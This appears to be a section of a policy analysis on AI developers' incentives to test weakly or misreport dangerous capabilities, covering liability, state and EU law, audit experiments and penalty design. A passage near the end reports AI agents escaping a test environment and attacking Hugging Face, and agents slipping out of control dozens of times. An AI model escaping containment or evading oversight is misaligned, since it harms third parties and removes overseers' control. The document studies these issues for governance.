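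The objection applies most strongly to a large developer that does no testing. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. Testing for dangerous capabilities has become normal among the companies with frontier safety frameworks. Those companies have also warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

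There is little or no case law on developers of general-purpose models, though. Courts in different states may disagree about whether a developer is responsible for what criminals do with its model, as they already do about gun manufacturers.

Measurement error also makes the victim's case harder to prove, because the victim usually has to show that the harm would probably not have happened if the developer had been careful. If the test the developer skipped would have caught 70% of dangerous models, the victim can argue that it would probably have caught this one. If it would have caught only 40%, the developer can reply that it would probably have missed the danger anyway. Skipping a test therefore carries less legal risk when the test is less likely to catch dangerous models.

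Tort law therefore discourages refusing to test at all much more than it discourages doing only modest testing. A developer that runs the usual tests but skips the expensive trial has followed industry custom, and a victim would need an expert to explain what the trial might have found.

### Environmental audits

American companies have faced a similar choice over environmental audits, which check whether their own factories comply with pollution law. An audit can find problems before they do damage, but a regulator or a neighbour who sues can also use the report as evidence.

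Oregon passed a law in 1993 to reduce this risk, and more than 20 states followed with two main kinds of law. Privilege laws keep audit reports out of legal proceedings. Immunity laws waive penalties for violations that a company finds, reports and corrects. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected to many of these laws because they could hide evidence and protect serious offenders.

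The EPA issued its own audit policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It must generally report the violation within 21 days and correct it within 60. If the company didn't find the violation through systematic checks, the punitive part is reduced by 75%. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm, and the EPA can still recover any money a company saved by breaking the law.

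A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that state privilege and immunity laws led companies to audit more. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported under the EPA's policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The self-reported violations were typically minor, and more of them concerned paperwork than emissions. The comparison can't show whether companies had few serious violations or didn't report them.

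Inspections seem to matter more than confidentiality. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Immunity from prosecution also increased reporting. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, more than 90% of companies that carried out audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did.

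Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less. But companies chose whether to take part, so those that did may already have been trying to improve.

In terms of the worked example, an inspector raises the chance that an untested company will have to pay, while privilege lowers the cost of knowing. The environmental evidence favours inspection. But a factory inspector can compare emissions with a legal limit, using instruments that both sides accept. An inspector of AI models would have to use the same imperfect tests as the developer, and would probably know less about how to get the model's best performance.

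### What current law requires

Statutes can change the incentive by requiring tests, by requiring developers to publish the results, or by punishing false statements about them. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act is stricter about testing.

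| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | As the developer's own framework provides | As the developer's own framework provides | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Disclosure | Public summary of assessments made under the framework | Public summary of assessments made under the framework | Documentation for the AI Office |
| False statements | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Banned, with a good-faith exception | Fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
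| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither state law prescribes a particular test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines its thresholds and assesses whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer can still choose a high threshold or an easy test, and it can change the framework later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

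The duty to disclose has the same limit, since it covers only the assessments a developer carries out under its own framework. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of those risk assessments, their results and the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes much the same requirement in California, which a developer can meet in a system card. A developer whose framework calls for two assessments therefore has fewer results to report, and possibly fewer awkward ones to explain, than a developer whose framework calls for ten.

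Both states also require reports on risks from the developer's internal use of its models. California's law, as reproduced by CounselStack, requires a summary of "any assessment" every three months or on another reasonable schedule. This covers assessments that exist but doesn't set how many there should be. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company that investigates slowly may have a later deadline.

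The penalties are small compared with the costs of safeguards. If the units in the worked example are millions of dollars, a developer that breaks its own framework by skipping the test adds at most 1 to its expected cost of 12 in California, or 3 for a repeat violation in New York, so it still saves money by not testing. California's legislators reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million while considering the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but even the original maximum would have raised the expected cost only to 22, which is still less than 25.

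The laws could have a larger effect through private lawsuits. New York's act doesn't let victims sue over violations of the act, but it leaves their other legal rights intact. Courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. If a developer broke the law by ignoring its own testing promises, a victim's chance of winning might rise well above 30%. No court has yet decided whether violations of these laws are evidence of negligence.

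### Statements made without much evidence

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibit large developers from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks. They exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that hasn't tested its model may sincerely believe that the model is below the threshold, but saying so confidently in public could still be unreasonable without evidence.

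A developer can more safely say that it has no evidence that a model crossed a threshold, or say nothing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* worries that the law's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk will make companies avoid the subject. Large developers can't stay completely silent, because the law requires them to publish summaries, but their executives don't have to discuss the risk in interviews. The good-faith exception makes it less likely that a developer will be punished for an honest mistake about a noisy result. It also gives a developer with ambiguous evidence some room to choose the more convenient interpretation, if that interpretation is reasonable.

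### The duty to test in Europe

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer therefore can't avoid this duty by choosing not to find out what the model can do.

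Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to elicit a model's capabilities properly and to report their evaluations to the AI Office. The office can also request information and run its own evaluations of a model.

The possible fines are much larger than in the United States. A company with a yearly turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. In the worked example, even a 2% chance of such a fine would add 24 to the expected cost of not testing, bringing it to 36 and making testing the cheaper choice. This assumes that the AI Office would notice a missing or inadequate test and be willing to fine the company that much for it.

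Victims in Europe have less help from AI-specific law because the EU abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025. However, a revised directive on defective products covers software put on the market after December 9, 2026. A manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but it can't rely on its own ignorance alone.

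### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A high test result can also hurt a developer by leading a government to restrict its model. The most prominent possible example is the export-control order that the US government imposed on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026.

The immediate cause was a report of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released the same underlying model to the public as Fable and, with fewer safeguards, to selected partners as Mythos. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak for Fable. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

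The next day, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

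The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic later reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

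The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic had expanded the list of organisations with access, and the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The company was also in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the cause as hotly debated.

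No new capability test prompted the order, but the model's known capability still seems to have mattered. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports an administration official as saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do what Amazon had demonstrated, the reputation of Anthropic's model helps explain why the government acted against that model alone. Anthropic had helped create that reputation by repeatedly warning that models of this class were too dangerous for general release.

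A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. On that account, the order resulted from Anthropic's response to the jailbreak, though a rival could still conclude that it is unwise to report a high capability. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. This suggests that officials were concerned about highly capable models more generally, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

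The government lifted the controls on June 30, and public access to Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's concessions in the settlement. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interferes with harmless coding requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a significant amount of computing power.

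The possibility of such an order makes testing less attractive. Suppose a positive result in the worked example had a 10% chance of leading to a government restriction that cost the developer 300. The expected cost of testing would rise from 25 to 31, and the developer would test only if it expected to pay for untested harm at least 77.5% of the time. The effect would be smaller if the government was likely to discover the capability anyway. In the Fable case, the government had worked with Anthropic on testing Fable's safeguards before release, and several companies had contacted officials about the jailbreak.

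Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the order as arbitrary and imposed after the fact. A developer can't tell in advance which test result would bring a restriction, so it may try to avoid any that could. Outside testers may become more cautious too. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and a report by Amazon's own researchers led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's best products.

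## From weak testing to false statements

A developer that tests its model can still mislead the public about the result, even without lying. Misreporting means describing a model's capability in a way that the developer's own evidence does not support, whether by false statement, selection or omission. Weak testing is not misreporting if the developer describes it honestly. But a developer that wants a low score can test weakly on purpose, and outsiders usually cannot tell that it has.

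### Ways to get a low score

In the earlier example, the threshold is 50 points and the developer acts on any score of 41.8 or higher. Suppose its new model's true score is 55, and the developer wants to release it without more safeguards. The table lists the developer's options, roughly from hardest to easiest for outsiders to detect.

| Practice | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Modest elicitation | Testers spend a week on prompts and tools when a month would have raised the score | A much better result from someone with similar access |
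| Stopping early | Testers look for faults in a high score but accept a low one at once | A testing plan written in advance |
| Rerunning and choosing | The developer runs the test ten times and publishes the lowest score | Records of every run |
| Narrowing the threshold | After a high score, the developer decides that "significant help" means help with every step | The published wording and earlier decisions |
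| Omitting results | The system card leaves out a session in which biologists got dangerous help | An employee or outside tester who was there |
| Stating a falsehood | The developer publishes 40 when the test gave 55 | The original data |

The order isn't exact, since a company that automatically logs every run will find it harder to hide a rerun than a worrying conversation between two experts. Still, a report based on modest elicitation, early stopping or selected runs can be true in every sentence, whereas one employee with the data can disprove a false number. Legal bans on false statements therefore give a developer that wants a low score a reason to test weakly instead of lying.

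People can do several of these things without meaning to deceive anyone. A team that hopes for a low score will suspect a bug if the score is high but accept a low one without checking. Anthropic followed this pattern when it surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 and followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk.

### Ten runs and one published score

Noise makes it easy to get a low score by selection. In the example, a model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of scoring below 41.8 on a single run. If the developer runs the test n times, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them clears the model is

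1 − 0.95^n

With ten runs, the false-clear rate rises to about 40%, but the developer can still truthfully describe its test as having a 5% rate.

The table adds a model that is 5 points over the threshold, and testers whose weak elicitation lowers every score by 6 points.

| True score | Elicitation | Cleared by one run | Cleared by the best of three | Cleared by the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
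| 50 | Full | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 50 | 6 points short | 33% | 70% | 98% |
| 55 | Full | 0.4% | 1% | 4% |
| 55 | 6 points short | 7% | 21% | 54% |

Reruns alone seldom clear a model that is well over the threshold. Reruns combined with weak elicitation clear the model at 55 more than half the time, which neither practice would do alone. With full elicitation, the lowest of ten scores averages 7.7 points below the true score, which is nearly all of the 8.2-point safety margin.

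Running a test ten times is good practice if the developer publishes all ten scores, but publishing only one misleads people. The average of the ten would have a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, so a model whose true score is 50 would almost never average below 41.8.

The formula overstates the danger if the runs are not independent. Scores vary less between runs that use the same questions, because an unusually easy or hard set of questions shifts them all in the same direction. A developer could get more variation by changing the questions, prompts, tools or marking scheme between runs, and could defend each change as an improvement.

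Noise also makes selection hard to prove afterwards. Suppose the developer publishes a score of 41 and an outside tester later gets 50. Two honestly reported scores with this much noise would differ by at least 9 points about a fifth of the time, so the gap could easily be chance. To show selection, an outsider would need either the records of the developer's other runs or similar gaps across many models.

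### Pressure on the people who decide

The most direct testimony about pressure on these decisions comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. In a personal account from February 2026, he described how the company had prepared for two of its higher thresholds. One, CBRN-4, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other, AI R&D-5, concerned a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

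People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect such models from theft by state-backed programmes. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky did not believe the company could reach that level of security in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting its products so much that the effect would be similar.

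Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's risk assessment felt "subject to distortive pressure". Staff knew that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could be extremely damaging to the company, and he thought it would do the public little good. He perceived "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls", but he wished the pressure were not there.

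GovAI describes the same incentive as one of Anthropic's justifications for changing the policy. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one, which could have misled the public about the risk. GovAI largely agrees with Anthropic's reasons. It also points to a perverse incentive in the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. To justify going ahead with weaker safeguards, Anthropic would have had reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.

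Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the incentive existed and that at least one senior person felt it, because he was involved in the work and the admission is awkward for his employer. But he was arguing for removing the commitments that caused the pressure, so the account helps his case. GovAI's analysis does not independently confirm his account, because GovAI assessed Anthropic's reasoning and had not observed the company's decisions.

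The account gives much less information about what Anthropic did. Karnofsky does not describe any test result that staff changed, hid or explained away. His belief that the decisions were reasonable is also limited evidence, because people under pressure can misjudge how it has affected them.

Anthropic's solution was to make crossing a threshold less burdensome. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in a Risk Report, which describes whatever level of risk exists, than in a document meant to show that the company has met a standard. According to GovAI, when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic now promises only to pursue the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap.

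The same revision removed AI R&D-4, the lower threshold, for replacing a junior researcher. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic removed the threshold in the same month that its tests could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached it. The timing alone does not show that the Opus 4.6 results caused the removal, although it looks like moving a threshold after seeing the result. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and Karnofsky had been pushing for a revision for about a year.

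Less than nine months later, Anthropic told investors that the remaining threshold for AI research was met. This fits the idea that a company is more willing to declare a threshold crossed when doing so burdens it less. But this is only one case, and Anthropic's models had improved in the meantime.

A less burdensome threshold also gives the public less protection. GovAI thinks that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. GovAI had always thought a pause unlikely, but it doubts that admitting such risks in a report would prompt governments and competitors to act, as a pause might have.

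### Late, missing and poorly argued reports

Outsiders can easily see when a whole report is missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, a short form of system card, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but no results were public when the model came out.

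These cases do not show that the companies had alarming results to hide. A company rushing to release a product may finish it before the paperwork. But by the time a late report appears, people are already using the model, and withdrawing it is harder than delaying it would have been. Labels such as "experimental" and "not a frontier model" also let a developer decide whether it owes the public a report.

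Other reports appear on time but do not support their conclusions. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies, reviewed reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). It mainly objected that models often did well on tests of dangerous capabilities, yet the companies usually did not explain why the results indicated safety. It also criticised the elicitation in some of the tests.

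A badly argued conclusion can still be correct. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 but still agreed that the risk was very low. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from a weak published argument whether the developer misjudged the model, only that they would have to take the developer's judgment on trust.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

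The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, soon accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law, by not following its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with High cyber capability from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

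OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said, as it had in the system card, that the safeguards are necessary only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said the model had not shown such autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

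Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure this ability.

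OpenAI thus applied different burdens of proof to two abilities of the same model. It treated the model as having High cyber capability without definitive evidence, and as lacking long-range autonomy without a definitive test. Under OpenAI's interpretation, the judgment about autonomy decided whether the safeguards were necessary. Yet in 2025 the company had moved long-range autonomy to a "research category", which receives less formal attention. Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he strongly disliked that change, because he thought autonomy was emerging rapidly and OpenAI should track it at the top level.

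OpenAI published its interpretation of the threshold, so readers could see it and object, as several did. But they could not easily check the judgment about autonomy, which rested on proxy tests and the opinions of OpenAI's own experts.

OpenAI's caution about cybersecurity also exposed it to the complaint. If it had waited for definitive evidence before treating the model as High, its framework would not have called for the disputed safeguards, and the Midas Project would have had no broken promise to point to. A company that sees this may become less willing to treat a doubtful result as crossing a threshold.

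The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Neither the office nor a court has since announced a decision on the complaint.

### Missing risk tiers and a lawsuit

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a more straightforward accusation, which Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, describes. In May, OpenAI had published the *Frontier Governance Framework* that SB 53 requires. The company promised in it to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories:

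- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that an AI system slips out of human control

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for either. It either assigned tiers privately and did not report them, or skipped the assignment it had promised to make.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations. It had published evaluations of both models under the *Preparedness Framework* and rated Astra Critical, the highest level, for cybersecurity. That rating makes it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to make the model look harmless. However, the Midas Project points out that the *Preparedness Framework* includes no assessment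 for loss of control, so the published evaluations did not replace the missing tier.

The omission was awkward because in July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the incident that agents had escaped.

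The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with a small amount of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the Attorney General's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

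California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and no court had ruled on the allegations by mid-November. The case is mainly about whether OpenAI contained and monitored its models, so a win for California would not show that OpenAI misreported what a model could do. But because the state is willing to sue over safety statements under ordinary business law, a developer's public assurances carry some legal risk even when they don't concern a capability threshold.

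### Reasons to exaggerate the danger

Developers may also gain from making a model seem more dangerous than it is. A model that could break into secure networks sounds powerful, which may attract customers, investors and journalists. Alarm can also encourage legislators to pass rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry's leading companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that the company had supported SB 53, which exempts smaller developers from its main requirements.

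Some past warnings proved too cautious. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This shows that a developer can overestimate a danger, which will sometimes happen even when it acts honestly on limited information.

More recent events also fit the suspicion, though they don't show that Anthropic exaggerated. Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met shortly before its shares began trading, when evidence of rapid progress might have appealed to investors. But a company about to sell shares has a legal duty to tell investors about important risks. The shares rose when Anthropic later postponed a training run, although investors may have had other reasons to buy. Other models could reproduce the demonstration that had caused the alarm about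 Fable 5.

Stronger evidence shows that being seen as dangerous hurts a developer. Anthropic's own warnings probably contributed to the June export-control order, and its biology safeguards turned away legitimate researchers. Warnings can also help a plaintiff. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California notes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous.

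The two incentives can affect the same company because they apply to different statements. A general warning that AI will soon be very powerful has few drawbacks for the company and may bring publicity. A formal finding that a particular model has crossed a threshold can bring extra safeguards, delays and legal duties. A developer could therefore exaggerate what AI in general will do while understating what its new model can do. Its dramatic public warnings are not evidence that its test reports are unbiased, nor are they a reason to dismiss an alarming test result.

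The balance of incentives also depends on what a threshold requires. If a developer already has the necessary filters, it loses little by declaring that its model has crossed the threshold, and it may earn credit for caution. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied biology safeguards before they were sure their models needed them. If crossing a threshold would mean a long pause, the pressure is much more likely to favour a finding that the model hasn't crossed it, as Karnofsky described.

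### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat on what happens when companies pay for their own measurements. Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose a customer. The experiment tried a different arrangement.

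The study covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for the new arrangement and left the others under the ordinary one. In the new arrangement, they made several changes at once:

- they assigned auditors to factories at random
- they paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund
- they sent independent technicians to repeat some of the measurements
- in the second year, they paid auditors partly according to the accuracy of their reports

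Technicians also took measurements at factories under the ordinary arrangement. The auditors' readings there clustered just below the legal limits, although true emissions were typically higher. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), but the technicians found that 59% did.

Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The difference held when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both arrangements, so it was not just because the new arrangement had more honest auditors. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters reduced theirs the most. The researchers introduced central payment, random assignment, repeat measurements and bonuses for accuracy together, so the experiment cannot show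 how much each contributed to the improvement.

AI developers have at least as strong a stake in the result as the factories did, and they usually run the decisive tests themselves, without even a hired auditor. The experiment shows that measurements can be badly distorted when the company being measured controls them, but the size of the distortion in Gujarat can't be used to estimate the distortion in AI testing. Leading AI companies publish long reports that many experts read, while a factory auditor's report had a much smaller audience. Some employees of these companies also joined because they worry about the dangers of AI.

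The pattern that exposed the Gujarat auditors would also be hard to find in AI test results. The researchers had readings from hundreds of factories under the same legal limits, so they could see that too many fell just below the limit. Frontier developers release only a few models each year and test them in different ways. Even a cluster of scores just below a threshold could have an honest explanation. A developer might remove virology from a model's training data to keep the model below the threshold, which would make it safer, much as a factory might install a filter to meet a legal limit.

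A repeat measurement with the developer's prompts and tools could reveal that a published score was false or unusually low. But if the developer's elicitation was weak, the repeat score would be low too. To detect the weakness, a second tester would have to develop its own prompts and tools, with enough time and access to do it well. The Gujarat technicians had an easier job because they could measure a chimney's emissions without help from the factory.

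It would also be harder to assign AI evaluators at random than it was to assign auditors in Gujarat, which already had a market of auditors who could all do roughly the same work. According to GovAI, Anthropic argues that broad outside review is not yet feasible because there are no well-established organisations to do it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them, for example by committing to work with them. Central payment might not make evaluators fully independent, because they may still hesitate to offend a developer if they need its permission to test its next model before release.

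The lower pollution in Gujarat also depended on the regulator being able to act on accurate reports. It could order a factory to close or have its electricity cut off, so a factory that could no longer count on a false reading had good reason to clean up. An AI developer that receives an accurate but unwelcome result has the same reason to add safeguards only if crossing a threshold has consequences that the developer cannot remove by rewriting its own framework.

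## When honest reporting can be made to pay

The researchers in Gujarat gave auditors a reason to report accurate readings by changing who hired them and how they were paid. More generally, economists and statisticians have studied which penalties, tests and rules lead a self-interested party to report the truth, or at least to act as if it had. Their results depend on assumptions about what the developer knows and what a regulator can check, and some of these assumptions fail for dangerous capabilities. In the examples below, a regulator "clears" a model by accepting it as below the threshold, which lets the developer release it without further safeguards.

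### Penalties when the check is noisy

Suppose clearance is worth 100 to a developer. After the developer reports that its model is below the threshold, the regulator retests the model. The retest flags 30% of false reports and, because of noise, 10% of honest ones. A flagged developer keeps the 100 it earned from releasing the model but pays a penalty.

A developer that reports falsely expects to pay 30% of the penalty, so lying stops paying once the penalty exceeds 100/0.3, or about 333. An honest developer expects to pay 10% of it. If the penalty is above 100/0.1, or 1,000, even the honest developer loses by claiming clearance, and would rather add safeguards that its model doesn't need. Only a penalty between about 333 and 1,000 deters false reports without driving out honest ones. If clearance is worth G, and the retest flags false reports at rate d and honest reports at rate f, the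 range is

G/d < penalty < G/f

When the two rates are equal, for example because the retest is saturated, the retest doesn't distinguish false reports from honest ones. The range then disappears, and no penalty works, however large.

Changing the number of retests doesn't help either. If the regulator retested only half of the models, both rates would halve and the range would shift to 667 to 2,000, but the top would still be three times the bottom. Only a more accurate retest would raise that ratio.

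Models of deterrence that leave out false accusations miss the upper limit on penalties. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) studies a trader and a risk manager, both played by language models. A trader caught misreporting loses the gain and also pays a penalty. Leaving aside the cost of writing the report, misreporting is unprofitable when the detection rate times the sum of gain and penalty is at least as large as the gain. With a gain of 100 and a detection rate of 30%, the penalty must be at least 233. The condition sets no maximum, so a penalty of 5,000 would also satisfy it. But if the check also flagged 10% of honest reports, cancelling their gains and imposing the penalty, honest parties would drop out once the penalty rose above 900.

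*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) includes false accusations in its model. Decisions there are most accurate at the lowest level of auditing that deters cheats. More auditing than that only harms honest applicants, because no cheats are left to deter. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will choose severe penalties and few checks, whereas a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would check more and punish less.

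This advice suits applicants who know whether they qualify. A developer with ambiguous results can only estimate the probability, q, that its model has crossed the threshold, and the penalty's position within the range then matters a great deal. The developer expects the retest to flag its report with probability 0.1 + 0.2q, and it will claim clearance as long as that probability times the penalty is less than 100.

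| Penalty | The developer claims clearance if it puts the chance of a crossing below |
|---|---|
| 350 | 93% |
| 500 | 50% |
| 700 | 21% |
| 909 | 5% |

A penalty of 350 deters only developers that are nearly certain their models have crossed the threshold. If a false clear is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should claim clearance only when the chance of a crossing is below 5%, and enforcing that standard takes a penalty of about 909. This is close to the upper limit, so a small mistake by the regulator could drive away honest developers. If the retest actually flagged 12% of honest reports, an honest developer would expect to pay 109 for a clearance worth 100, and would stop applying.

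If clearance is worth $100 million, the maximum fines in California and New York, $1 million to $3 million per violation, are far below this range and would be too small even if the retest caught every false report. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is large enough for the leading companies, and for some it would exceed the upper limit.

### Approval tests that unsafe applicants avoid

A regulator can also require the developer to pass a test before it clears a model. Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, analyses this arrangement for new drugs. The company knows more than the regulator about whether its drug works, and has to pay for a clinical trial to win approval. If the trial costs C, approval is worth R, and the test approves a useless drug with probability α, a company with a useless drug expects to gain αR − C. It stays away if

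α < C/R

Under this rule, bad applicants do better by not applying, so the regulator doesn't need to recognise them. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021), reviewing Tetenov's result, explains that the rule protects the regulator in the worst case, so the regulator doesn't need to estimate how many applicants are bad.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average from the same trial, so it applies. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. Reducing the false-approval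 rate to 0.5% would make it unprofitable again to apply with a drug known to be ineffective.

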